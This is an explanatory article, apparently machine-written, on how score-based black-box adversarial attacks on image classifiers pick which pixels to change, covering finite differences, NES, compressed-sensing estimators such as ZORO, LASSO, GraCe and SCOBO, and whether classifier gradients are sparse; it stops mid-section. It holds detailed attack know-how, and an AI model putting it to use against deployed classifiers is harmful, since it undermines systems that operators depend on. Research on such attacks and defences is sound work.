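# How black-box adversarial attacks choose which pixels to change: compressed sensing, principal components and feature importance

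## What is a black-box attack, and why does it take so many queries?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in a picture and return a score for each class in a fixed list. Researchers have known since 2013 that adding a faint pattern to a photograph, often too faint for a person to notice, can make such a network confidently misclassify it. Commercial systems are vulnerable too. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) produced an image that still looks like a photograph of skiers but that Google's Cloud Vision service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%.

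How an attacker does this depends on their access to the classifier. A white-box attacker has the network itself, including its weights. They can define a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse, and compute its gradient, the vector of rates at which the loss changes with each input value. One backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient, and the attacker then nudges the input values to raise the loss. A black-box attacker can only send images to the classifier and read its answers. Sending one image and reading the answer is one query, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may make while attacking one image.

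Query budgets exist because queries take time and cost money. Clarifai, an image recognition company, charged upwards of 2.40 US dollars per 1,000 queries when Ilyas and colleagues checked. At that rate, a million-query attack on a single picture costs about 2,400 dollars.

Black-box attacks also differ in what the attacker learns from each query. A score-based attack uses the classifier's output scores, or a loss that the attacker computes from them. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) gives a widely used loss, the probability of the top class minus that of the runner-up, which the attacker reduces until the two classes change places. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label, so most small changes to the image produce no visible response. Some attackers avoid querying for gradients by training or borrowing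 a surrogate model, a network whose gradients they can compute, and hope that images that fool the surrogate will also fool the target. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) sorts 20 black-box attacks along these lines, with a further group for those that fit none of the usual settings.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must make it give a label the attacker chose in advance, which is harder. The success rate is the share of correctly classified images that an attack makes the model misclassify within its budgets.

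In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found that targeted attacks on Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into classes, needed far fewer queries when they could read the network's scores. With scores, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. With labels only, it succeeded on 90% and took a median of 2.7 million. Label-only attacks, also called decision-based attacks, have improved a great deal since then. The one in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) is meant for query budgets so small that its warm-up phase, about 15 queries per image on standard models, uses a noticeable share. The two papers are only loosely comparable, since the 2018 figure covers one targeted attack under one particular limit on how much the image could change. Javeri and colleagues still describe score-based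 attacks as typically more query-efficient, and most of the work on finding influential inputs has been on score-based attacks.

### Which limits call for a short list of pixels

The altered picture has to keep its original content, so researchers set a numerical limit on the change. The original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$ each have $d$ input values (pixels times colour channels), and each value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

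The $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to any single input value at some $\epsilon$. A common setting on ImageNet is $\epsilon = 0.05$, about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The $\ell_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The $\ell_0$ limit caps the number of changed positions. For images, this usually means the attacker may change at most $k$ pixels, each to any colour.

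The attacker's best strategy is quite different under each of these limits. For a small change $v$, calculus gives $L(x+v) \approx L(x) + \langle g, v\rangle$, where $L$ is the loss, $g$ is its gradient and $\langle g, v\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The attacker wants the permitted $v$ with the largest inner product.

| Limit | Best change according to the gradient | Predicted rise in the loss |
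| --- | --- | --- |
| $\ell_\infty$, size $\epsilon$ | move every input value by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry | $\epsilon$ times the summed magnitudes of all gradient entries |
| $\ell_2$, size $\epsilon$ | move along the gradient itself | $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the gradient |
| pixel budget $k$ | repaint the $k$ pixels with the largest predicted gains, each in an extreme colour | the sum of those $k$ gains |

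Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained the $\ell_\infty$ row in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In a linear model, if each input can change by at most $\epsilon$, the effect on the output can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, makes these changes in a single step.

An attacker under an $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ limit therefore doesn't need to choose a small set of pixels. A good direction is enough, and it may change the entire image. Finding influential inputs can still help such an attacker, but only in deciding where to use queries. Under a limit on the number of pixels changed, the attacker must also choose which pixels to change. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and there are roughly $10^{170}$ ways to pick 50 of them, before choosing their colours.

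### The price of one gradient

A black-box attacker can't run the backward pass, but can still measure the gradient from outside. The directional derivative of the loss along a vector $v$ is the rate at which the loss changes as the image moves along $v$, and it equals $\langle g, v\rangle$. Two queries approximate it:

$$\langle g, v\rangle \approx \frac{L(x+\delta v) - L(x)}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a small step. This is the finite-difference method. A smaller $\delta$ gives a more accurate estimate in principle, but rounding and noise in the returned scores then swamp the difference, so attackers tune it by hand.

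If $v$ is 1 at input value $i$ and 0 everywhere else, the formula gives the $i$-th entry of the gradient. To get every entry, the attacker queries the original image once, then makes one more query for each input value. Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so $d = 268{,}203$ and one full gradient takes 268,204 queries (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018, *Prior Convictions*). That costs about 640 dollars at the Clarifai price above. An attack that follows the gradient needs a new gradient after each step.

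*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used the two-sided version of the formula, which queries the image at $x+\delta v$ and at $x-\delta v$ and so doubles the number of evaluations to 536,406. At the tens of milliseconds per evaluation that the paper reports for a graphics processor, a single gradient takes hours. *ZOO* instead estimated and updated a small batch of coordinates at a time, sampling the batches to work on important pixels first. The idea of choosing pixels by influence thus goes back to one of the earliest score-based attacks.

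### Random directions

Nothing forces the attacker to probe one input value at a time. Ilyas and colleagues adapted a general optimisation technique, natural evolution strategies (NES), which probes in random directions. Each round goes as follows. Draw a vector $u$ whose $d$ entries are independent Gaussian random numbers, query the image at $x+\sigma u$ and at $x-\sigma u$ for a small $\sigma$, and multiply $u$ by the difference between the two results. After $m$ rounds, add everything up and rescale:

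$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(L(x+\sigma u_j) - L(x-\sigma u_j)\bigr)\,u_j$$

Each bracket, divided by $2\sigma$, approximates $\langle g, u_j\rangle$, so a direction gets a positive weight in the sum if it points uphill and a negative weight if it points downhill. On average the weighted vectors reproduce the gradient, because the average of $u\langle g,u\rangle$ over Gaussian $u$ is exactly $g$. The attacker then moves each input value by a small step according to the sign of $\hat g$, clips the result back inside the $\ell_\infty$ limit and starts again. In the 2018 tests, $\sigma$ was 0.001 and each estimate used 50 random points.

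An average over so few directions is a very rough estimate. The inner product of $\hat g$ with $g$ is about $\|g\|^2$, but the squared length of $\hat g$ is about $(1 + d/m)\|g\|^2$, because each direction adds random noise. The cosine of the angle between $\hat g$ and $g$ is therefore about $1/\sqrt{1 + d/m}$, or roughly $\sqrt{m/d}$ when $m$ is much smaller than $d$. For 100 directions on Inception v3 it is 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A cosine of one half would take about 89,000 directions.

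Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry allowed NES up to 10,000 queries per image in untargeted attacks on Inception v3. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, 22.2% of attacks failed, and the successful ones took 1,735 queries on average. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, 34.4% failed, and the successful ones took 2,938 queries on average.

They argue that combining the same answers more cleverly would mostly not help. The $m$ answers are $m$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns, and the standard way to solve such an underdetermined system is least squares, which takes the shortest vector that fits all the equations. They prove that this solution has the smallest error in its class when nothing is known about the gradient beforehand, and that NES comes close to it. The numerical bound in their appendix is too loose to support the claim about NES. For 100 queries it allows a gap of $1.25\,\|g\|^2$ between the two methods'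 inner products with the gradient, which is larger than the gap could ever be. But an intermediate line of the same proof is enough to support the claim. Random directions in 268,203 dimensions are very nearly at right angles to each other, so with 100 queries the two inner products typically differ by only a few percent.

Least squares is the best choice when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient, but an attacker who knows something about its structure can do better. If most of the gradient is in a few entries, the attacker can use sparse recovery methods. If neighbouring pixels have similar gradient entries, the attacker can probe them together as tiles.

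Some attacks never estimate the gradient. In random search, the attacker proposes a random change $u$, queries the changed image, and keeps the change only if the loss has moved the right way. Javeri and colleagues write $f$ for the gap between the top two classes, so the attacker keeps the change if $f(x+\mu u) - f(x)$ is negative, where $\mu$ is the step size. Each proposal takes one query, so the total number of queries depends on how often proposals succeed. Knowing which inputs are influential would help the attacker choose a better $u$.

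### A fifth of the signs

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how much of the gradient an attacker needs, using 1,000 random ImageNet images. They computed the true gradient for each image, kept the correct sign for a chosen percentage of the input values, set the remaining signs at random, and took one fast-gradient-sign step with $\epsilon = 0.05$. When they kept the correct signs at a random 20% of positions, the classifier got more than 60% of the images wrong.

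The random signs on the other 80% number over 200,000, so their effects almost cancel out, and the step raises the loss by about a fifth as much as a perfect step would. To first order, a perfect step with $\epsilon = 0.01$, between two and three brightness levels, would raise the loss by the same amount. The result therefore reflects the fragility of undefended classifiers as much as anything about gradients.

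The 60% figure overstates the attack's effect, because it is a share of random images and a classifier of that period got some of them wrong without any attack. Inception v3, for example, had an accuracy of 78%. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) repeated the experiment in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, counting only images that the classifier had got right beforehand (792 out of 1,000 for ImageNet). They also ran it on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). On all three datasets, correct signs for the 30% of input values with the largest gradient entries led to errors on about 70% of images. The finding therefore holds under the stricter count, but mainly in the $\ell_\infty$ setting, since the effect was much weaker on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_2$ limit.

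Partial knowledge of the gradient's signs matters because learning all of them takes too many queries. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly cite a lower bound for an idealised attacker who learns, after every query, exactly how many signs in a guess are wrong. Even that attacker needs at least $d/\log_2(d+1)$ queries to determine all the signs, which is about 14,900 for Inception v3. A practical attacker therefore has to settle for knowing some of the signs, and the experiment shows that this can be enough.

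Yet measuring 20% of the input values one at a time still takes over 53,000 queries. The 20% were chosen at random, so on its face the experiment is evidence against the idea that particular pixels matter. Choosing them well could still reduce the number of signs the attacker needs. A random fifth of the positions carries about a fifth of the gradient's summed magnitude. If the largest 5% of entries also carried a fifth, their signs alone would have the same effect for a quarter of the queries. The possible saving thus depends on how unequal the entries are, and Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found them fairly similar in size, which would limit it. The attacker also has to locate the large entries before measuring them, and a selection method has to do this with fewer queries than the finite differences it replaces.

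### Three things "influential" can mean

Papers on these attacks speak of important, salient or influential pixels, and they don't all mean the same property.

An input value is most commonly called important when its partial derivative is large, meaning that a tiny change in the value has a strong effect on the loss. Finite differences measure this derivative, which is the right quantity for an attacker who will make only tiny changes.

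An attacker with a pixel budget needs to know the effect of repainting a pixel completely, and the derivative can be a poor guide to that. Suppose the gradient at a pixel changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance as its colour changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) proves that the effect of a full repaint differs from the derivative's prediction by up to $\lambda C/2$, where $C$ is the number of colour channels. For a step of 0.05 in each channel, this error bound is 400 times smaller but the predicted effect is only 20 times smaller, so the derivative is a much better guide for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker at any single pixel.

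The paper also reports how well the predicted effect of repainting one more pixel correlated with the true effect, at points along an attack when some pixels had already been repainted. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench collection. On five ImageNet models it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predictions were useless or slightly worse. On two ImageNet models trained to resist attacks, repainting a pixel from the 0.1% with the largest predicted gains helped the classifier on average. The correlations might be better on the first move, when the image is still clean. The attacker can instead measure the true effect directly, but that takes one query per pixel for each colour tried, or 89,401 queries to try one colour at every pixel of an Inception v3 image.

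Pixels can also be influential as a group. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry state the attacker's problem as finding a vector of length 1 with the largest possible inner product with the gradient. A pixel is influential in this sense if it has a large weight in such a vector, whatever its own derivative. For example, an image might have one input value with derivative 5 and a patch of 100 neighbouring values with derivative 1 each. If the change may have a Euclidean length of 1, applying all of it to the single value raises the loss by 5, while spreading it evenly over the patch raises the loss by 10. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit with $\epsilon = 0.05$, changing the patch raises the loss by 5 and changing the single value raises it by 0.25. An attacker should prefer the single value only if they may change just one value. The patch also takes fewer queries to find, since one query that moves all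 100 values together measures their combined effect, whereas testing them separately would take 100 queries, each measuring a small effect.

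## How can compressed sensing find influential pixels from few queries?

A query that changes many pixels at once measures the sum of their effects. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, recovers the individual effects from a few such sums if most of the effects are zero or nearly zero. In a black-box attack, the unknown effects are the entries of the loss gradient.

### Too few equations

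The attacker picks $m$ probes $z_1,\dots,z_m$, each a vector with $d$ entries. For each probe, finite differences with step size $\delta$ give a measurement $y_i \approx \langle z_i, g\rangle$. If the probes are the rows of an $m \times d$ matrix $Z$, the measurements form a linear system, $Zg \approx y$, which the attacker wants to solve for $g$. When $m$ is smaller than $d$, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements, because some nonzero vectors are at right angles to every probe, and adding one to a solution leaves $Zg$ unchanged. The attacker therefore needs a rule for choosing among the solutions.

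Least squares takes the shortest one, which is

$$\hat g_{\text{LSQ}} = Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}y .$$

Multiplying by $Z^\top$ makes this estimate a weighted sum of the $m$ probes, so if every probe covers every pixel, the estimate does too. Keeping the squared length small also favours spreading the estimate over many entries, since one entry of 4 adds 16 to the squared length while four entries of 1 add only 4.

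Up to scale, the NES estimate is $Z^\top y$, the same formula without the middle factor. That factor only corrects for overlap between the probes, so the two estimates are close in the proof by Ilyas and colleagues.

Suppose only one of the 268,203 input values affects the loss, and the attacker uses 790 random probes. The least-squares estimate puts about 0.3% of its squared length on the correct position and spreads the rest over the others. This makes it almost useless as an attack direction, but the entry at the correct position is still about 28 (the square root of 790) times the typical size of the others. Sparse recovery methods use this difference to find the position and discard the other entries.

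### Eight pixels and four probes

In a small example, an image has eight pixels, and only pixel 6 matters, with a derivative of 4. The attacker doesn't know this and makes four probes, each moving every pixel up or down by the same small amount.

| Probe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $z_1$ | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 4 |
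| $z_2$ | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − | −4 |
| $z_3$ | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − | 4 |
| $z_4$ | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | −4 |

Least squares gives $(0, 1, -1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1)$. This fits all four answers exactly and has a smaller Euclidean norm than the true gradient (2.8 against 4), but it gives weight to four pixels that have no effect.

An attacker who assumes that at most one pixel matters can find the solution from the table. The answers have the sign pattern + − + −, which only column 6 matches. No column has the opposite signs, so the only one-pixel solution is a derivative of 4 at pixel 6. Each extra probe doubles the number of pixels that can have distinct patterns, so 20 well-chosen probes would be enough for all 268,203 input values of Inception v3. This is why the number of measurements in sparse recovery grows with the logarithm of $d$.

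If all eight derivatives were 1 instead, the answers would be 8, 0, 0 and 0, and least squares would recover the gradient exactly. The best one-pixel solution, a derivative of 2 at any one of the pixels, would leave a residual 87% as long as the answer vector. The attacker could tell from this poor fit that the sparse assumption was wrong.

Four probes are also too few if two pixels matter. If pixels 1 and 4 each have a derivative of 1, the answers are 2, 2, 0 and 0. The answers are the same if pixels 2 and 3 have those derivatives instead, so the attacker can't tell the two cases apart.

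### What makes a set of probes good enough

A matrix has the restricted isometry property if it roughly preserves the length of every sparse vector. For vectors $v$ with at most $4s$ non-zero entries, the condition is

$$(1-\delta_{4s})\,\|v\|^2 \;\le\; \|Zv\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta_{4s})\,\|v\|^2 ,$$

where $\delta_{4s}$ is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the step size $\delta$). The difference between two gradients with $s$ non-zero entries each has at most $2s$ non-zero entries. If $Z$ preserves its length, the two gradients must give clearly different answers. In the eight-pixel example, the difference between the two-pixel gradients has four non-zero entries and $Z$ maps it to zero, so the property fails there.

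Random probes have the property if there are enough of them. Let each entry of $Z$ be $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ with equal probability. For any fixed vector $v$, the average of $\|Zv\|^2$ is exactly $\|v\|^2$, and the fluctuations shrink as $m$ grows. The property has to hold for every support at once, and there are roughly $(ed/s)^s$ supports of size $s$, where $e$ is 2.718. The number of probes therefore has to grow with the logarithm of that count, which is of order $s\log(d/s)$.

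### ZORO

Cai, Mckenzie and colleagues (2021), in *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)*, built a general black-box optimiser on this idea. Given the user's guess for the sparsity level $s$, ZORO draws $m = b_1 s\log(d/s)$ random vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s, where $b_1$ is a constant that they recommend setting to about 1. It reuses these vectors at every step, which is safe because the restricted isometry property covers all sparse gradients at once.

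At each step, ZORO queries the current point and the $m$ probed points, computes the differences $y$, and looks for the vector with at most $s$ non-zero entries that fits $y$ best. Checking every possible support would take far too long, so it uses CoSaMP (compressive sampling matching pursuit), an algorithm that Needell and Tropp published in 2009. CoSaMP starts from an estimate of zero and repeats these operations:

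1. Subtract the answers that the current estimate predicts from the real ones. What is left is the residual.
2. Multiply the residual by $Z^\top$. This gives each pixel a score for how well its column of signs matches the residual.
3. Select the $2s$ pixels with the largest scores, ignoring sign, and add the pixels already in the estimate.
4. Fit the original answers by least squares using only the selected pixels. There are at most $3s$ of them, so there are now more equations than unknowns.
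5. Keep the $s$ largest entries of the fit and set the others to zero.

In the eight-pixel example with $s=1$, the scores are $(0, 8, -8, 0, 8, 16, 0, 8)$. Pixel 6 has the largest absolute score, and four pixels tie for second. Whichever of the four CoSaMP selects along with pixel 6, the fit gives 4 to pixel 6 and 0 to the other pixel, so one iteration is enough.

ZORO then moves the current point a short distance against the estimated gradient, or along it if an attacker wants to raise the loss. Finally, a proximal step, which needs no queries, applies any constraints the user already knows, such as a valid range for each input value.

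The table shows the number of measurements for Inception v3, using natural logarithms and $b_1 = 1$.

| Sparsity level $s$ | Measurements per estimate | Share of a full finite-difference gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 102 | 0.04% |
| 100 | 790 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 5,600 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 32,900 | 12% |

With the 10,000-query budget from the previous section, an attacker could take 12 steps at $s=100$ but only one at $s=1{,}000$. The computation also grows with $s$, since the probe matrix has 1.5 billion entries at $s=1{,}000$.

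### What ZORO's guarantee covers

After $n$ iterations of CoSaMP, the error of the estimate satisfies

$$\|\hat g-g\| \;\le\; (\psi+\rho^{n})\,\|g\| + \frac{2\tau\sigma}{\delta}+\frac{\tau\delta H}{2}$$

with a probability extremely close to 1. Here $\rho$ is a constant below 1, so the $\rho^n$ term fades as CoSaMP runs. The constant $\tau$ is about 10, and $\sigma$ is the largest error in any returned loss value. The $\psi$ term is the cost of ignoring everything outside the $s$ largest entries, and is zero if the gradient really has at most $s$ non-zero entries.

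The last term comes from curvature, which makes a finite difference deviate from the true derivative. $H$ is an upper limit on the summed magnitudes of all second derivatives. Because each probe changes every input value, the curvature of every pair of values can add to the error, and Inception v3 has 72 billion such pairs. The bound is therefore useful only if most second derivatives are negligible as well.

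Cai and colleagues allow gradients that are compressible rather than exactly sparse, meaning that the $i$-th largest entry is at most $i^{-1/p}\,\|g\|$ for some $p$ between 0 and 1. Their convergence proof needs $\psi$ to be at most 0.35, and the $s$ this requires depends heavily on $p$. With the paper's approximate constants, $s=15$ is enough if the entries fall as $1/i^2$ (where $p=0.5$). If they fall as $1/i^{1.11}$ (where $p=0.9$), $s$ has to be about 13,600, and one estimate takes about 40,000 measurements even with $b_1=1$. So a gradient that is compressible in the paper's sense can still take many measurements to recover, and whether classifiers' gradients are compressible at all is disputed.

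The recommended $b_1=1$ is also outside the guarantee. The theorem requires $\delta_{4s}$ to be at most 0.3843, so $Z$ must not change the squared length of any $4s$-sparse vector by more than 38%. With $s=100$ and 790 random probes, by the standard theory of random matrices, $Z$ should nearly triple the squared length of some of these vectors, even among those whose nonzero entries all lie in one arbitrary set of 400 positions. Limiting the increase to 38% takes at least 12,800 probes, 16 times as many. The 790 in the table is thus a rule of thumb that the proof doesn't support, though it may work well in practice because typical gradients are easier to recover than the worst case.

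For a convex function (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima), ZORO needs on the order of $s\log(d)/\varepsilon$ queries in total to get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. A classifier's loss is not a convex function of the image, and for non-convex functions the paper proves only that ZORO reaches a point where the gradient is small. This takes about $s\log(d)/\varepsilon^2$ queries, and the proof requires the gradients to be exactly sparse. An image with a small loss gradient may still be correctly classified.

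ZORO performs as the theory predicts on problems built to be sparse. Cai and colleagues minimised a quadratic function of 200 variables, of which 20 mattered, and constrained every variable to be non-negative. ZORO used a tenth as many queries as coordinate-by-coordinate finite differences and a third as many as SPSA, a classic method that probes one random direction per step. When they kept 20 important variables and increased $d$, ZORO's query count grew much more slowly than SPSA's.

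### Reusing the last support

ZORO starts from scratch at every step, although the influential pixels may hardly change between steps. AdaZORO, a variant in the same paper, first makes only $s$ queries and fits them by least squares using the pixels from the previous estimate. If the fit is good, it uses the result, which at $s=100$ takes 100 queries instead of 790. If not, it makes the remaining queries and runs CoSaMP. If that fit is also poor, it raises $s$ by one, adds more queries to those already made, and tries again. In the worst case, it makes about as many queries as ordinary finite differences.

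The published pseudocode's check on the reused support doesn't work. It fits $s$ query answers with $s$ unknowns, and a random system of that shape almost always has an exact solution, so the misfit is zero whether or not the old support is still right. For the check to work, an attacker would need more than $s$ queries, say $1.2s$ or $1.5s$.

Cai and colleagues tested AdaZORO on minimising the risk of a portfolio of 225 assets. The gradient estimates had between 40 and 72 non-zero entries, which is not very sparse, but AdaZORO was still twice as query-efficient as SPSA and five times as query-efficient as finite differences.

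### Other ways to recover a sparse gradient

Before ZORO, Wang, Du and colleagues estimated gradients with a method based on LASSO, a regression technique from statistics (*Stochastic Zeroth-order Optimization in High Dimensions*, 2017). Qiu and Tong later proposed GraCe, which needs fewer queries in theory (*Gradient Compressed Sensing*, 2024). SCOBO, from Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, handles the harder case in which each query reveals only which of two points has the higher value (*A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, 2020).

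| Method | What it reads | Assumption about the gradient | Order of queries per estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LASSO | noisy values | at most $s$ non-zero entries | $s^2\log d$ |
| ZORO | values with bounded error | sorted entries shrink as a power of their rank | $s\log(d/s)$ |
| GraCe | exact values | the $s$ largest entries hold at least a share $\rho$ of the squared length | $s\log\log(d/s)$ |
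| SCOBO | which of two values is larger | summed magnitudes at most $\sqrt s$ times the length | $s\log(2d/s)$ |

**LASSO.** Wang and colleagues use the same $\pm1$ probes but choose the gradient that minimises

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(y_i-\langle z_i,g\rangle\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|g_j| ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Their version also estimates the value at the unprobed point instead of subtracting it.) Penalising the sum of magnitudes favours sparse answers. In the eight-pixel example the magnitudes in the least-squares solution add up to 6, while those of the true gradient add up to 4.

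The penalty also shrinks the entries it keeps. With $\lambda=1$, the formula gives pixel 6 a derivative of 3.5 instead of 4. If the true derivative were below 0.5, the estimate would be zero everywhere. This explains why, as the ZORO paper reports, LASSO stopped making progress near the minimum, where gradients are small, unless $\lambda$ was lowered along the way. Shrinkage does not affect an $\ell_\infty$ attack that needs only the signs of the derivatives, unless it reduces an entry to zero.

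Of these methods, LASSO has the guarantee most directly about finding influential inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that if they keep only the entries of the LASSO estimate above a threshold $\eta$, then with high probability every entry they keep is influential and they miss none whose derivative is larger than $2\eta$. They assume that the function depends only on the same $s$ inputs everywhere. Image classifiers don't satisfy this assumption, because the pixels that matter differ from picture to picture.

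The $s^2$ in the table is a more practical obstacle. If the hidden constant were 1, an estimate at $s=100$ would take 125,000 queries on Inception v3, and above $s=146$ it would take more queries than the full gradient. The constant might be smaller, though, and the proof shows only that on the order of $s^2\log d$ queries are enough, so LASSO may need fewer in practice.

**GraCe** chooses each probe after seeing the results of earlier ones, whereas the methods above can send all their probes in one batch. It first randomly divides the pixels into groups, in practice slightly more than $s$, so that most groups contain at most one influential pixel.

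Finding that pixel can take as few as two probes. One changes every pixel in the group by the same small amount, and the other changes each pixel in proportion to its number. In the eight-pixel example, the results are 4 and $6\times4=24$, and dividing the second by the first gives the pixel's number, 6.

In practice, the other pixels in a group also have small derivatives, which distort the ratio. GraCe gives the same number to a whole block of pixels, so rounding to the nearest block number corrects some of the error. It also flips the signs of pixels at random so that the small effects tend to cancel. It then keeps the block it identified, discards the rest, and repeats with finer blocks. Each round removes most of the interference, so the next round can use many more blocks, and the number of rounds grows only as $\log\log(d/s)$. At the end, GraCe measures the few remaining pixels one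 by one.

GraCe's double logarithm saves little at the size of an ImageNet picture. With $s=100$ and the settings that Qiu and Tong used for their synthetic tests, the group size on Inception v3 starts at 1,877, then falls to 94 after one round and 2 after the next. Over 143 groups, GraCe needs at most about 860 queries, slightly more than ZORO's 790. At $s=1{,}000$, GraCe needs up to 7,200 and ZORO 5,600. The proof also requires a much stronger signal than these settings provide for, because the influential entry in a group must be more than about 135 times the combined length of all the others. This is still far below the constant of about 579,000 for the older algorithm that GraCe adapts.

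GraCe did best in all three of Qiu and Tong's tests against 12 other methods, but the ranking of the others varied a lot. On a quadratic function of 10,000 variables, 10 of them important, GraCe reduced the objective to 0.5% of its starting value and ZORO reduced it to 51%. On another synthetic function of the same size, GraCe reached 0.4% and ZORO 2.5%. The third task was to weaken the connection between two vertices of a real network by changing its links, with 13,225 variables. GraCe reached 32%, LASSO 34% and plain random directions 41%, while ZORO made no progress. The paper calls this task an attack, but it doesn't involve an image classifier. ZORO's results vary so much across just three functions that these figures are not a good guide to how the methods would compare on an image classifier.

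GraCe also assumes that the returned values are exact, and ratios of small differences are sensitive to noise. Qiu and Tong list this as a limitation, along with the fact that GraCe does not use the supports it found at earlier steps.

SCOBO keeps only the sign $y_i$ of the finite difference along each probe $z_i$. It then finds the vector $v$ that agrees best with the signs by maximising $\sum_i y_i\langle z_i,v\rangle$ over vectors whose length is at most 1 and whose magnitudes sum to at most $\sqrt s$. In the eight-pixel example, the signs are + − + −. Adding up the probes with those signs gives $(0,2,-2,0,2,4,0,2)$, and with $s=1$ the best $v$ has all its weight on pixel 6. A derivative of 0.4 would have given the same signs, so SCOBO estimates the gradient's direction but not its length. This is enough for an attacker who takes steps of a fixed size.

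The theorem allows some comparisons to be wrong, as long as each is right with the same probability $p$ above one half. The number of probes needed to estimate the direction with an error of $\sqrt{\Delta}$ is of the order of $\Delta^{-2}(p-\tfrac12)^{-2}\,s\log(2d/s)$. Even if every comparison is right, an error of 0.5 at $s=100$ takes 55,000 probes on Inception v3 if the constant is 1. This is 64 times the 860 probes given by the table's formula, which leaves out the factors $\Delta^{-2}$ and $(p-\tfrac12)^{-2}$.

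Cai and colleagues note that label-only attacks can be turned into problems of this kind. For any direction away from the original image, there is a distance at which the label changes, and the attacker wants the direction with the smallest such distance. To compare a new direction with the current one, the attacker queries the image at the current distance along the new direction and checks whether the label has changed. SCOBO's sparsity assumption would then apply to the gradient of this distance, not the gradient of the classifier's loss. The SCOBO paper tests the method on synthetic functions and simulated robots, and proves convergence only for convex functions.

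### Later work

ZORO, GraCe and SCOBO all need a value for $s$, which an attacker doesn't know. *Fully Adaptive Zeroth-Order Method for Minimizing Functions with Compressible Gradients* (2025) starts from a small guess and doubles it until a level succeeds, using about $b\,s\ln d$ measurements at each level for a constant $b$. On Inception v3, starting from $s=100$ with $b=1$, the levels would use 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and up to 160,000 measurements. Because of the doubling, all the failed levels together use fewer queries than the one that succeeds. The theory still assumes compressible gradients and the restricted isometry property, and it requires $\delta_{4s}$ to be below 0.22665, a stricter limit than ZORO's.

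Another line of work requires the solution to be sparse instead of assuming that the gradient is. This suits an attacker who can change at most $k$ pixels. The basic method, hard thresholding, takes a step along an estimated gradient and then keeps only the $k$ largest entries of the total change. *Optimization over Sparse Support-Preserving Sets* (2025) proves that with such a limit the number of queries need not depend on $d$, even for dense gradients. Without the limit, this is impossible for smooth, strongly convex functions unless one makes extra assumptions. The method also allows a further constraint on the non-zero entries, such as keeping an image's colours within the valid range.

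Hard thresholding can undo progress, however. Suppose the budget is one pixel, the best change is $(1, 0)$, and the current change before thresholding is $(0.9, 1)$, which is a distance of 1.0 from the best. Thresholding keeps the larger entry and gives $(0, 1)$, which is 1.4 from the best. The gradient estimates must be accurate enough to outweigh such losses, and estimates from few queries are not very accurate. *New Insight of Variance reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* (2026) identifies this conflict as the main limitation of SZOHT, a 2022 algorithm of this type. It tries to ease the conflict with variance reduction, which corrects each rough gradient estimate using an earlier, more careful one.

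## Are the gradients of image classifiers sparse enough?

ZORO and similar methods save queries only if a few entries account for most of the gradient. Two groups tested this on an ImageNet classifier and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues computed the loss gradient of Inception v3 at 5,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set. They plotted the share of a gradient's squared length held by its $k$ largest entries by magnitude, averaged over the images. They repeated this with the gradients rewritten in a wavelet basis, which describes a picture as a sum of small localised patterns of different sizes, and in a basis from principal component analysis. They found no significant sparsity in any of the three bases and concluded that compressed sensing lacks the structure it needs, though they noted that the gradients might be sparse in some other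 basis.

Cai and colleagues, who developed ZORO, sorted the gradient entries at 100 random points of an attack problem and plotted them. The curve falls quickly, and they call the gradients highly compressible.

Both plots can be right, because they show different quantities. A plot of sorted entries shows how small each entry is relative to the largest one. A plot of the cumulative share shows their combined size, and a quarter of a million tiny entries can add up to a large share of the total. The groups also used different points and problem sizes (Cai and colleagues give $d$ as 65,536, about a quarter of the values in an Inception v3 image), but these differences aren't needed to explain the disagreement.

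### How fast the entries have to shrink

Suppose the largest entry is 1, the $i$-th largest is $i^{-q}$, and $d$ is 268,203.

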